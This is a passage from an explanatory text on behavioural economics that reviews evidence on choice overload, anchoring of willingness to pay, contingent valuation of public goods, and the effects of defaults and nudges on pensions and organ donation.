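Regularity also applies to the option of choosing nothing. If a shop adds more jams, someone who would have bought none may find one she likes, but nobody who would have bought one should now leave without any. Choice overload is the idea that larger selections can make people less likely to choose anything, or less satisfied with what they choose.

Sheena Iyengar and Mark Lepper published the best-known evidence in 2000. They set up a tasting table in an expensive grocery store and gave everyone who stopped a coupon for $1 off any jam of that brand:

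| Jams on the table | Shoppers who passed | Stopped | Bought a jam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 260 | 104 | 31 |
| 24 | 242 | 145 | 4 |

Accounts of the jam study usually report that 30% of people who stopped at a display of six jams bought one, compared with 3% of those who stopped at a display of 24. The larger display may have attracted more casual browsers, so it is fairer to count everyone who passed. On that basis, 12% bought a jam when there were six and 2% when there were 24, which is still a large difference. In another experiment by the same researchers, people who chose from six chocolates rated their satisfaction at 6.3 out of 7, compared with 5.5 for people who chose from 30. When offered a box of chocolates or money as payment for taking part, 48% of those who had chosen from six took the chocolates, compared with 12% of those who had chosen from 30.

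### An average close to zero

*Can There Ever Be Too Many Options?* (Scheibehenne, Greifeneder and Todd, 2010) combined 63 results from 50 experiments with 5,036 participants. The average effect size was 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.12), where a positive number means choice overload. Scheibehenne had also repeated the jam study in a German supermarket with 504 people and found no overload. Effects were about 0.27 larger in published articles than in unpublished ones, which suggests some publication bias.

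An average of zero could mean that the size of a selection never matters, or that a larger selection helps some people and harms others. The results varied more than chance alone would explain, though removing the six highest and six lowest eliminated most of the excess variation. In a 2003 experiment by Alexander Chernev, having 16 chocolates to choose from instead of four was worse for people who simply chose (an effect of 0.72) but better for people who had first described their ideal chocolate (−0.36). Each figure comes from fewer than 50 people, but the meta-analysis also found that people with expertise or clear prior preferences benefited from larger selections. This fits the weak thesis of construction, since the people who had trouble were those who still had to work out what they wanted.

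Chernev, Bockenholt and Goodman (2015), in *When Product Assortment Leads to Choice Overload*, analysed 99 results from 7,202 people and identified four conditions that make overload more likely:

- **Task difficulty:** the decision itself is hard, for example because time is short.
- **Complexity:** the options are hard to compare.
- **Uncertain preferences:** people don't know how much they care about each attribute.
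- **Goal:** people want to minimise effort, or are not committed to buying anything.

After accounting for these conditions, the overall effect was significant. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the earlier average of zero, because an average across experiments depends on how many experimenters made the choice difficult. For the same reason, neither figure shows how often overload happens in ordinary shops.

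An easy choice can remain easy with many options. In *No Such Thing as Too Much Chocolate* (2017), Moser, Phelan and colleagues asked 611 people to pick a chocolate bar from an online shop that offered between 12 and 72. The bars differed mainly in flavour, and one person in ten would receive the bar they picked. The number of bars had little or no effect on how satisfied people were with their choice. No one saw fewer than 12 bars, so the study can't rule out overload that begins with a smaller selection.

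### Were the tests too weak?

Researchers usually count a result as overload only if people are more likely to choose nothing from a large selection than from a small one. Dean, Ravindran and Stoye (2024), in *A Better Test of Choice Overload*, argue that this misses many cases, because without overload people should be much less likely to choose nothing from the large selection. Suppose that each jam has a 2% chance of tempting a given shopper to buy, independently of the others. About 11% of shoppers will buy from a table of six jams, and 1 − 0.98^24 = 38% from a table of 24. Overload could cut the share who buy from the larger table from 38% to 12%, and the usual test would miss it because 12% is still more than 11%. The 38% is probably too high, because someone who doesn't want one jam may not want any, but the problem remains if the true figure is lower.

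Dean and colleagues propose observing choices from many small sets as well as the full set. Each set contains a default, which people keep if they choose nothing else. Their first test is for regularity, which means that the share of people who keep the default should be no higher in the full set than in any smaller set.

Their second test is whether any random utility model could produce the results. Suppose that 20% of people give up the default when the only alternative is a, b or c, and 40% give it up when any two of these are available. Under a random utility model, the people who prefer a, b and c to the default must then be different people, so at least 60% should give it up when all three are available. If only 50% do, no random utility model fits, even though fewer people choose the default than in any smaller set.

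They tried both tests on 1,832 people recruited online. The default was 7 points, worth $3.50, and the 12 alternatives were sums written in words, such as "five plus eight plus zero minus nine". Only two of the sums came to more than 7. Everyone chose once from the full set and nine times from random sets with one or two of the sums.

In the 23 smaller sets that contained something better than the default of 7 points, people kept the default less often than in the full set, a sign of overload. The difference was statistically significant for five of these sets, even after a strict correction for testing all 78 small sets. Comparing the averages would have hidden this, because most of the small sets contained nothing better than the default. People kept it 70.7% of the time in the smaller sets and 22.3% of the time in the full set. The second test rejected random utility models too, and the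 choices fitted a model in which some people switch to the default as soon as they face two sums instead of one.

This is good evidence of overload but not of constructed preferences, because presumably everyone wanted more points. People may just have stopped adding before they found a better option. Someone who checked six of the 12 sums at random would miss both of the better ones 23% of the time. The full set probably also left people better off than a typical small set, since most small sets contained nothing better than the default.

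### The cost of looking

Overload can begin with very few options outside the laboratory too. Long, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *The choice overload effect in online recommender systems*, ran an experiment with 1.6 million shoppers on sites owned by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. If a customer asked a seller about a product but didn't buy it within five minutes, she received a message recommending that product, either alone or with up to three similar ones.

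Shoppers were most likely to buy when a message showed two products, and less likely when it showed three or four. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *As Few as Three Options Can Be Too Many for Online Shoppers*, about two-thirds of the decline came from people who didn't start looking. The decline was larger for expensive products and on working days, and smaller for clothes.

Search theory explains such behaviour by the time and effort it takes to examine each option. Time and effort alone can't explain it, because a shopper who sees 24 jams could taste six and ignore the rest. The larger selection must also make tasting the first jam seem less worthwhile. The economist Emir Kamenica suggested in 2008 that this could happen if shoppers infer from a small selection that the shop has kept only its most popular products.

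Suppose that finding a jam she likes is worth $4 to a woman, after paying for it, and that tasting one costs her $1 in time and effort. If a shop stocks only its six best sellers, she has a 50% chance of liking any one of them, so a taste is worth 0.5 × $4 = $2 and she starts tasting. Another shop adds 18 unusual jams, each with a 10% chance of pleasing her, and she can't tell which are the best sellers. Her chance of liking a random jam is now:

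(6 × 0.5 + 18 × 0.1) ÷ 24 = 20%

Tasting a jam is worth only 80 cents to her, so she walks past. She would buy from the smaller selection but not the larger, although her taste in jam is the same in both shops.

This explanation fits the jams better than the Alibaba messages, which always listed the product the customer had asked about first. She already knew she was interested in it, and seeing others gave her little reason to think it was worse. Long and colleagues suggest that shoppers expect to regret a wrong choice, and that the effort of comparing more products to avoid making one puts them off. This could explain why the decline was larger for expensive products, where a mistake costs more, but the experiment didn't measure regret directly.

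## Do people know how much a thing is worth to them?

The woman who walked past the 24 jams knew that a jam she liked would be worth $4 to her. Economists usually assume that shoppers know such things, and the Becker-DeGroot-Marschak procedure gives accurate prices only if they do. Researchers can test this assumption by showing people an arbitrary number, called an anchor, before they name a price. In 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African nations in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. People then estimated the true number, and their estimates were higher if the wheel had stopped on a higher number. But they were estimating a fact, and someone who knows little about the United Nations can still know what a bottle of wine is worth to her.

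### Prices and social security numbers

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it. Either answer could lead to a real purchase.

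| Product | Average WTP, lowest fifth of numbers | Average WTP, highest fifth | Correlation with number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 0.42 |

Each fifth contained only about 11 students, so the averages are imprecise, but all six correlations were statistically significant. Yet more than 95% of the students priced the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which product was better without knowing how much either was worth.

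Ariely and colleagues call this pattern coherent arbitrariness. A person's first price is partly arbitrary, but her later prices are consistent with it. They suggest that people have a range of acceptable prices instead of a single value. Suppose a woman would pay somewhere between $5 and $30 for the average wine and between $10 and $50 for the rare one. If someone offers her the average wine for $25, the price is within her range, so she could say yes or no, but she has to answer. If she says yes, she will use that answer as a precedent. She will conclude that the rare wine must be worth more than $25, and she will keep her later prices consistent with both judgments.

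### Paying people to listen to a scream

The students might have taken the number as a hint about what the products cost in shops. In their second experiment, Ariely and colleagues therefore used something with no market price, a high-pitched scream played through headphones. After 132 people had heard 30 seconds of it, the researchers asked some whether they would hypothetically listen again for 10 cents, asked others the same about 50 cents, and asked a third group neither question. Everyone then stated, nine times and for real money, the least they would accept (WTA) to hear the sound for 10, 30 or 60 seconds.

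People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those who had seen no anchor. Because the 50-cent group asked for more, they sold their time less often and earned $1.53 instead of $2.16. The gap between the groups didn't shrink over the nine rounds, even as people came to know the sound well. Within each group, prices rose sensibly with the length of the sound.

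A third experiment, with 90 students, made the sounds and the payments ten times as large and took the anchor from three digits of the social security number. Students with numbers above the median asked for $5.76 on average and the others for $3.55. The order of the sounds mattered as well:

| Order | 100 seconds | 300 seconds | 600 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest first | $3.78 | $5.56 | $7.15 |
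| Longest first | $2.01 | $3.65 | $5.16 |

The two groups named their first prices for different lengths of sound. Students who began with 600 seconds asked for only 1.4 times as much as those who began with 100, though the sound lasted six times as long. Each student then adjusted up or down from her own first price, so the two groups' prices ended up far apart.

If people take the anchor as information, the first one they see should count no more than later ones. In another experiment, 44 students heard three different unpleasant sounds and considered a different sum before saying how much they wanted to be paid to listen to each. For half of them the sums rose from 10 to 50 to 90 cents, and for the others they fell from 90 to 10. For the last sound, the students who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents and those who had started at 10 asked for 45, so the first anchor outweighed the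 one they had just considered.

The researchers also tried an auction, in which the three lowest bidders in a group of six to eight heard the sound and were paid the fourth-lowest bid. Bids within a group grew more alike as people learned from others who had seen the same arbitrary anchor, but bids from groups with different anchors did not converge. The average payment for a sound was 8 cents in groups with a 10-cent anchor and 59 cents in groups with a $1 anchor.

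The anchors seem to have had a narrow effect. When students in the third experiment ranked the sound among 11 annoyances, it came just behind missing a bus by a few seconds, whatever their anchor had been. They apparently knew how unpleasant it was but not how to convert unpleasantness into dollars, which fits the weak thesis of construction. The problem isn't limited to money. In a sixth experiment, 59 people chose between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the sound. Those who had first considered one minute of sound would listen for 82 seconds on average to avoid the drink, compared with 162 seconds for those who had first considered three minutes.

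*Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, by Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, reports three studies in which people sometimes did not know whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. These results come closer to supporting the strong thesis, but only for unusual experiences.

### Why demand curves can mislead

A demand curve shows how much people buy at each price. Economists use it to estimate how much buyers value a product, assuming that someone who buys at $12 but not at $13 values it at between $12 and $13. A curve that slopes downward is weak evidence for that assumption. In 1962, Gary Becker pointed out that people who choose at random from what they can afford will also buy less when the price rises. Suppose a man has $12 and buys a random number of apples, from none to as many as he can afford. He will average six apples at $1 each and three at $2 each.

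Coherent arbitrariness poses a harder problem, because people's choices do follow their stated values. Suppose a new wine goes on sale in two similar towns, at $10 in one and $30 in the other. These opening prices act as anchors, so people's values for the wine end up spread evenly between $5 and $15 in the first town and between $15 and $45 in the second. At $12, 30% of the first town and everyone in the second will buy it. Each town's demand curve slopes downward and correctly predicts how residents will respond to a new price. But the curves imply very different estimates of how much people benefit from the wine, and the difference comes only from the opening price.

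Ariely and colleagues conclude that a market can give consumers what they choose without giving them what is best for them. They also suspect that wages, share prices and crime follow the same pattern, with people reacting strongly to changes and weakly to levels. They cite evidence that sudden, well-publicised increases in punishment reduce crime for a while, although comparisons between places with different punishments show less effect. Other explanations are possible, such as police effort fading after the publicity.

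### Weaker effects in later experiments

The importance of anchoring depends on the size of its effect, which later experiments mostly found to be smaller. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments*, by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, reports four laboratory experiments with students that used a computer-generated random number as the anchor. In the first, 79 students priced six products as sellers. The correlations between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21, and only one was significant. Buyers showed no effect, nor did 108 students who priced simple lotteries. Leaving out the explanation of the pricing procedure made little difference.

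Fudenberg and colleagues still think that anchoring is real but small, partly because in the first experiment, sellers with the highest anchors asked for more than those with the lowest for every product. Their products, participants and source of anchors differed somewhat from the originals, so it isn't clear which change weakened the effect. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the experiment with the scream more closely. They also found a weaker effect, which wasn't statistically significant.

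Li, Maniadis and Sedikides (2020), in *Anchoring in Economics*, combined 53 studies of anchoring on WTP and WTA. The average correlation was 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34), lower than any of the six in the first table. It means that a person whose anchor is one standard deviation above average will tend to name a price about a quarter of a standard deviation above average. The studies differed far more than chance would explain, and the kind of anchor was one reason:

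| Anchor | Studies | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random, such as digits of a social security number | 23 | 0.21 |
| Fixed, with no explanation | 20 | 0.28 |
| Related to the product, such as a price someone else paid | 10 | 0.42 |

Real payments made no clear difference once Li and colleagues allowed for other features of the studies. They found no significant publication bias in a formal test, but small studies with small effects seemed to be missing from their collection, so the average effect may be somewhat too high.

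### When people know that the number means nothing

People can sensibly consider what someone else paid, because that price may reflect quality or what shops charge. Even digits of a social security number may not seem arbitrary to the people who use them. In a 1999 experiment by Gretchen Chapman and Eric Johnson, about a third of participants said they thought the number was informative, and in another, 57% thought the experimenter wanted it to influence them.

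Researchers in Amsterdam had each of 316 participants roll a ten-sided die twice to set an anchor price between €0 and €9.90. Participants said whether they would sell a bottle of wine at that price, then stated the least they would accept. Each extra euro in the anchor raised the stated price by about 2 cents, with a 95% interval from −10 to 14 cents. In the original experiment, which used social security numbers as anchors, each extra dollar was associated with an increase of roughly 14 to 50 cents, depending on the product. This result therefore rules out most effects of the original size, at least for wine.

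The Amsterdam researchers also reviewed 19 experiments with real payments. They found an anchoring effect where participants could have thought the anchor was informative, and almost none where it was plainly random. They concluded that people too readily treat a number as informative, and that the number itself doesn't create a preference. If so, anchoring is weaker evidence that preferences are constructed than the original experiments suggested, since a buyer who is misled about quality can still have stable tastes.

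A direct test did not support this idea. In *Anchoring on valuations and perceived informativeness*, Ioannidis (2023) varied how much people learned about how the anchor was chosen. He expected more information to weaken the effect, but it made the effect stronger. The results of the experiment with three anchors are also hard to explain by information alone, though that experiment was small.

Both sides can agree that anchors have more influence when people are uncertain. The first Many Labs project found that anchors changed people's estimates of facts even more than in the original research, and few people know such facts exactly. In 11 later experiments with 3,552 adults, anchors had more influence on prices and other estimates when the quantities were larger, apparently because people had a wider range of plausible answers. This fits the idea that people have ranges of acceptable prices.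 The range should be narrower when a student who has bought many bottles of wine prices another bottle than when someone who has never been paid to listen to noise prices ten minutes of it.

### Pricing things that nobody sells

People have even less practice at pricing a clean lake or a colony of seabirds. These are public goods, which nobody buys individually, so they have no market price to show what they are worth. But a government agency may need a figure to decide whether protecting a lake is worth the cost, and a court may need one to decide how much a polluter owes. Visitors' spending on travel gives some evidence of a place's value, but it leaves out people who would pay to protect a place they will never visit. To try to include them, researchers use contingent valuation, a survey method in which they describe a change and ask people how much they would pay for it. They used it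 to value the harm from the Exxon Valdez and Deepwater Horizon oil spills.

Such surveys may be especially open to anchoring. The largest effect Li and colleagues found, a correlation above 0.8, came from a field experiment on willingness to pay for an environmental good. It was an outlier, and removing it lowered the average effect.

A second problem is scope insensitivity, which means that people offer about the same for a small benefit as for a large one. In 1992, Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported no statistically significant difference between what people would pay to clean up one polluted lake in Ontario and what they would pay to clean up all of them. In the best-known example, William Desvousges and his colleagues asked separate groups about saving 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds, and the groups offered similar amounts. Kahneman and Knetsch called the underlying problem embedding,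 meaning that people value a lake much less when they treat it as a share of what they would pay for all the lakes than when they price it alone.

They proposed that people are paying for moral satisfaction, the good feeling of contributing to a worthy cause. Helping one lake may feel about as good as helping a hundred. If that is right, the survey measures a real value, but one that people place on giving rather than on the lakes.

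Moral satisfaction can't be the whole explanation, because people are also insensitive to the quantities of ordinary groceries, which they don't buy to feel virtuous. In 1998, Shane Frederick and Baruch Fischhoff asked people how much they would pay for smaller and larger amounts of things like toilet paper and tuna. When the same person priced both amounts, the difference in price was 2.5 times as large as when separate groups priced one each. The students who priced 600 seconds of noise first had the same difficulty, even though they were asking to be paid.

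Kahneman and his colleagues compared such answers to ratings of loudness. If people can rate a tone with any number, one person may call it 10 and another 100, though both will agree that a second tone is twice as loud. Someone who has never bought a lake might use dollars the same way. Ariely and colleagues object that a dollar isn't an arbitrary unit, since people know what else it will buy. But their own experiments suggest that this knowledge doesn't always help people decide how much a thing is worth to them.

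### The scope test and the adding-up test

In 1993, an expert panel convened by the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) considered whether surveys of this kind were reliable enough to use. Its report made the scope test a standard check. Researchers ask one group about a smaller benefit and another group about a larger one, and the survey passes if the second group offers to pay significantly more.

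Passing is weak evidence that the answers are sensible, because a large enough sample can make even a small difference statistically significant. Suppose one group would pay $50 on average to clean one lake and another would pay $55 to clean ten, with a standard deviation of $60 in each group. With 200 people per group, the $5 difference could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 per group, the same difference is statistically significant, and the survey passes.

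It's also hard to say how much more the second group should offer. Cleaning ten lakes need not be worth ten times as much as cleaning one, because people may care most about having one clean lake to swim in. The adding-up test avoids this problem by asking a third group to value cleaning the remaining nine lakes. They must imagine that the first lake is already clean and that they have paid for it.

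The logic works as follows. If a woman would pay at most $50 for the first lake, she is equally well off with her money and no clean lake, or with $50 less and one clean lake. Suppose that from there she would pay at most x for the other nine. She is then equally well off with her original money and no clean lakes, or with $50 + x less and ten clean lakes. So the most she would pay for all ten at once must be:

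WTP for ten lakes = $50 + x

If she cares little about the other nine, x will be small, but the equation still holds. Since she would pay $55 for all ten, x should be $5. Now compare two sets of invented averages:

| Group's question | Consistent answers | Inconsistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| First lake | $50 | $50 |
| Other nine, after paying for the first | $5 | $45 |
| Sum of the parts | $55 | $95 |
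| All ten together | $55 | $55 |

Both sets can pass the scope test, because $55 is more than $50 in each, but only the first passes the adding-up test. With the second set, the same ten lakes are worth $95 per household if researchers ask in two steps and $55 if they ask once. A polluter's bill would depend on how researchers divided the question. If people offered $50 for each lake in turn, asking in ten steps would raise the total to $500.

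Some surveys don't tell the third group to imagine having already paid for the first lake. People in that group then feel $50 richer than they should, and might offer slightly more for the other nine lakes. For a household with an income of $60,000, this should explain very little of the missing $40.

Economists continued to disagree about the method long after the panel reported. In 2012, Jerry Hausman dismissed contingent valuation as hopeless, while Richard Carson defended it as a practical alternative when there are no prices. Rejecting every survey is also a problem, because an agency that leaves out the value of a lake has in effect priced it at zero. Agencies therefore have a reason to want a figure, but their need for one doesn't make any particular survey's figure accurate.

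The adding-up test is most informative when separate groups value one lake, nine lakes and ten lakes, because nobody can then adjust an answer to fit an earlier one. Researchers can easily get more consistent answers by asking each person all three questions, since people will notice how the amounts should relate. But a court would learn little about the level of damages from that consistency, because the students also charged more for longer sounds, however arbitrary their first price had been.

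## How far do defaults and nudges change behaviour, and why?

Many real decisions have a default, which is the outcome a person gets if she makes no choice. Under an opt-in rule, for example, she has to act to join a pension plan, while under an opt-out rule she is enrolled unless she acts. Both rules offer the same two outcomes, so the default shouldn't affect which one she ends up with if she knows what she wants and can switch easily.

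Setting a default is one kind of nudge. In 2008, Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein used the term "choice architecture" for the way options are arranged and presented, and defined a nudge as a change to it that predictably alters behaviour without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. Reminders and simpler forms are also nudges, but a sugar tax isn't.

### Pension defaults

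Madrian and Shea (2001), in *The Power of Suggestion*, studied an American company that began automatically enrolling new employees in its 401(k), a retirement account funded from their pay. Fifteen months later, participation was 48 percentage points higher among new employees and 11 points higher overall, according to a summary by Choi, Laibson and colleagues. Many of the new employees also kept both the default contribution rate and the default fund, a combination few earlier employees had chosen. So the default did more than speed up a decision that people were about to make anyway.

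Joining a plan isn't the same as saving for retirement, though. In *Smaller than We Thought?*, Choi, Laibson and colleagues (2024) studied nine firms that introduced automatic enrolment, automatic escalation (which raises an employee's contribution rate every year unless she opts out) or both. They compared 62,430 people hired in the year after the change with 55,937 hired in the year before. For each person, they calculated the constant contribution rate that would have produced her actual savings by the time she left the firm, after any withdrawals. For example, a woman who contributes 4% of her pay, gets nothing from her employer and withdraws half the balance when she leaves counts as having saved 2%.

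Using only the first year's contributions and the high acceptance of escalation reported in earlier research, the policies appeared to raise saving by 2.6% of income on average. The full calculation gave 0.6%. Several things reduced the effect:

- Employees hired before the change raised their own contributions over time and partly caught up.
- Most people turned down escalation. In a larger group of 21 firms, 43% accepted the first increase and 29% the third.
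- Many employees left before they had earned the right to keep their employer's contributions.
- People who left withdrew 42% of their balances as cash.

The estimate is based on a small sample of nine firms, and it assumes that people behave the same way in every later job and that every later employer offers the same plan. When Choi and colleagues instead assumed that workers accept escalation at the higher rate seen in plans run by Vanguard, a large investment company, the estimated effect of introducing both policies together rose from 0.8% to 1.1% of income, which is still modest.

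High turnover would weaken almost any pension policy, so it is weak evidence of what employees wanted. The catching up is better evidence, because it suggests that many people intended to save but were slow to start.

### Organ donors on paper and in hospitals

In 2003, the behavioural scientists Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked 161 people online whether they would be organ donors. Those given a default answer could change it with one click. When people had to opt in, 42% chose to be donors, compared with 82% when they had to opt out and 79% when there was no default.

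Johnson and Goldstein also compared European countries. Consent rates ranged from 4% to 28% in countries with opt-in laws, and from 86% to almost 100% in countries with opt-out laws. But the opt-out figures count everyone who hasn't objected, including people who have never thought about it. Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, criticised a popular presentation of this comparison as misleading. In most countries, the family can also refuse after a death, whatever the person's registered status. Actual donation rates differed far less than consent rates. After adjusting for other differences between countries, Johnson and Goldstein estimated 16.4 deceased donors per million people under opt-out laws and 14.1 under opt-in laws.

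Countries with opt-out laws may differ from others in ways that such adjustments miss, so following countries that change their law is more informative. *Opt-out defaults do not increase organ donation rates* (Dallacker, Appelius and colleagues, 2024) examined the switch to opt-out in Argentina, Chile, Uruguay, Sweden and Wales and found no increase in donation rates attributable to it.

Güntürkün, Studte and colleagues (2025), in *Crowding-out effects of opt-out defaults*, compared six places that switched with 18 countries that kept opt-in laws:

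| Donors per million people | Average change after switching | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deceased | +1.21 (+7%) | −0.70 to 3.12 |
| Living | −4.59 (−29%) | −8.63 to −0.55 |
| Total | −3.38 | −8.37 to 1.62 |

Unlike Dallacker and colleagues, they found clear increases in deceased donors in Argentina and Wales, which suggests that the choice of comparison matters. The fall in living donors is surprising. Güntürkün and colleagues found in surveys and experiments that people under an opt-out law were more likely to think there were already enough organs, and so were less willing to give a kidney to a friend or stranger. But England, Scotland and the Netherlands all switched during the COVID-19 pandemic, which disrupted transplants more in some countries than in others.

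Jansen, Wind and colleagues (2026) show in *Five years after introduction of an opt-out consent system for organ donation* that a default may give grieving families little evidence of what their relative wanted. In both England and the Netherlands, families refused donation more than half the time when the dead person had never stated a decision. The overall consent rate among potential Dutch donors stayed at about 35%. In England, the share of families who agreed to donation fell from 69% in 2020 to 57% in 2025. An official evaluation concluded that the new opt-out law probably didn't cause the fall, and trust in the health service declined over the same period.

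Registering under an opt-in system seems to have more effect. Kessler and Roth (2025) cite data from New England in which hospitals recovered organs 32 to 44 percentage points more often when a suitable donor had registered. Some of that gap may exist because people who register tend to have families who approve of donation, but registering also gives the family evidence of what the person wanted.

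### What is the average effect of a nudge?

In 2022, Stephanie Mertens and three co-authors combined 447 effects of nudges and reported an average effect size of 0.43. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the data. They averaged over several statistical models of how journals select results and of why small studies report larger effects:

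| Kind of nudge | Uncorrected | Corrected | Corrected, most precise result from each study |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as simpler wording | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |

In their article, the data for all nudges together were about equally likely whether the true average effect was zero or not. When only the most precise results were included, the data were about three times as likely if the average effect wasn't zero. The evidence against an average effect was strong only for some groups of nudges, including those that provide information. The corrected estimates for structural nudges are too uncertain to rule out either no effect or a fairly large one. These results don't show that nudges don't work, although the article's title is easy to misread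 that way.

Bakdash and Marusich (2022), in *Left-truncated effects and overestimated meta-analytic means*, found another sign of the same bias. Effects just above zero were common and effects below it were scarce, as one would expect if researchers had left unfavourable results unpublished. A few very large effects also pulled up the average, so 63% of the effects were smaller than the average of 0.43. Barnabas Szaszi and his co-authors argued that there was no reason to expect large and consistent effects, and that researchers should work out when and where particular nudges succeed.

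On the blog Data Colada, Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2022), in *Meaningless Means #1*, objected to the corrected averages as well as the original one. They looked up the studies behind some of the most extreme results:

- The largest effect on food choices (3.08) came from a cafeteria that served 50% more pasta for the same price. People ate more of it. The researcher who ran the study said that it didn't involve a nudge.
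- The most negative effect on food choices came from a menu that listed vegetarian dishes separately. The researchers had expected this to put diners off, so the result could equally have counted as a success.
- The largest effect of a reminder came from 20 white teenagers in a study of bedtime messages that had found no effect overall.

Correcting for publication bias can't make an average of studies on bigger portions and bedtime messages meaningful. Maier and his co-authors replied that their method allows for effects that vary. Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn answered that the problem is that the studies measure different things, not that their effects vary. Their objection doesn't make the figure of 0.43 valid, and it means the only sensible course for a government planning to send reminder letters is to look at trials of similar letters.

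### Government trials

DellaVigna and Linos (2020), in *RCTs to Scale*, had a more uniform set of studies. Two American "nudge units", teams that apply behavioural science to public services, gave them the results of every trial they had run, including those that nobody had published. Most of the nudges were letters or emails that used simpler language, reminders or comparisons with other people. DellaVigna and Linos compared them with trials from academic journals:

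| | Nudge units | Academic journals |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 126 | 26 |
| People | 23 million | 505,337 |
| Typical number of people per nudge | 10,006 | 484 |
| Share who acted without the nudge | 17.2% | 26.0% |
| Average increase | 1.4 points | 8.7 points |

A typical academic trial could reliably detect only effects of 6.3 percentage points or more. DellaVigna and Linos estimated that a trial without a significant result had only about a 10% chance of being published. When they corrected for this selective publication, their estimate of the average effect in academic trials fell to 3.2 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

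They concluded that publication bias could explain the whole gap. But the nudges also differed, because academics more often spoke to people in person, while government staff faced tighter constraints and had to settle for designs further from their ideal. Adjusting for such differences alone explained two-thirds of the gap. The two explanations overlap because researchers who meet people face to face can usually manage only small samples. Choi and colleagues report that the later published version attributes 60–70% of the gap to publication bias.

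These figures don't apply to defaults. DellaVigna and Linos excluded them to keep the nudges comparable. This removed only one trial, because government agencies could rarely change a default. They thought defaults tend to have larger effects. An increase of 1.4 percentage points can still be worthwhile when a nudge costs almost nothing. If rewording a letter to a million people had that effect, 14,000 more of them would act.

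The same difficulty in separating bias from weaker treatment affects research on climate-related behaviour. *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change* (Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 144 estimates of the effects of attempts to change behaviour such as recycling and energy use without paying people. After adjustment for bias, the average effect fell from 0.09 to zero, and the data were about 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not. But this result depends almost entirely on a model that treats smaller effects in larger studies as a sign of bias, and without models of that kind the evidence was inconclusive. Only 11 of the estimates concerned interventions that the original reviewers classed as nudges, and those gave slight evidence of a real effect.

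### Four explanations of defaults

People may keep a default because switching takes effort, because they take it as advice, because it becomes their reference point, or because they had no preference in the first place. Each explanation has different implications for what the person wanted:

| Explanation | Did she already have a preference? | What should weaken the effect |
|---|---|---|
| Effort | Yes, but switching costs her more than it is worth | Making it easier to switch |
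| Implied advice | She had goals but didn't know which option served them | Telling her that the default was set at random |
| Reference point | Yes, but her trade-offs depend on where she starts | Removing the default |
| No prior preference | No, or only a partial one | Giving her time and reasons to form one |

The effort of switching explains the effect of pension defaults fairly well. According to Choi and colleagues, Taha Choukhmane found that a one-off switching cost of $250 could account for the main patterns. A new employee who may leave before she can keep her employer's contributions gains little by joining at once, so she puts it off. If the firm enrols her automatically, leaving the plan isn't worth $250 to her either. As her right to the employer's money grows, joining becomes worthwhile, which explains why employees who weren't enrolled automatically catch up later. But the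 effort of a single click seems unlikely to explain the 40-percentage-point gap in the organ donor experiment.

Madrian and Shea thought some employees also took the default as investment advice. If so, the default changed what those employees believed, possibly without changing their preferences.

The reference-point explanation relies on loss aversion. Suppose a woman values the good she could do as an organ donor at 3 and her unease about it at 2, and counts losses double:

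- **Opt-in:** registering gains her 3 and costs her 2 × 2 = 4, so she doesn't register.
- **Opt-out:** leaving the register relieves unease worth 2 but costs her 2 × 3 = 6, so she stays.
- **No default:** neither side counts as a loss, and 3 is more than 2, so she agrees to donate.

She ends up as a donor under two of the three rules, though her values of 3 and 2 never change.

Johnson and Goldstein (2004) favour the last explanation in *Defaults and Donation Decisions*. They argue that people construct a decision about donation when they are asked. The default might then influence which reasons come to mind first, an idea that query theory develops. Johnson and Goldstein's account is compatible with both the strong and the weak thesis of construction.

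### Making everyone choose

Active choice removes the default by requiring people to pick an option. This can help separate the explanations, because everyone has to make the effort of answering and no option comes with an implied recommendation. *Putting public policy defaults to the test* reports that Thaler and Sunstein expected active choice to produce as many registered donors as an opt-out rule. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, 79% chose to be donors under active choice and 82% under an opt-out rule, but groups of about 54 people are too small to show that the two rates are equal.

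That result suggests that the opt-in default held back people who would have said yes if asked, but it doesn't show that they had already decided to say yes. People like the woman in the example would produce the same pattern, and so would people who made up their minds on the spot and found the case for donation persuasive. To tell these groups apart, researchers could ask people to choose actively, then give them a default later and see whether they stick to their first answer. Someone with a settled preference should switch back to it if switching is easy, while someone who formed her answer only for the occasion might follow the default.

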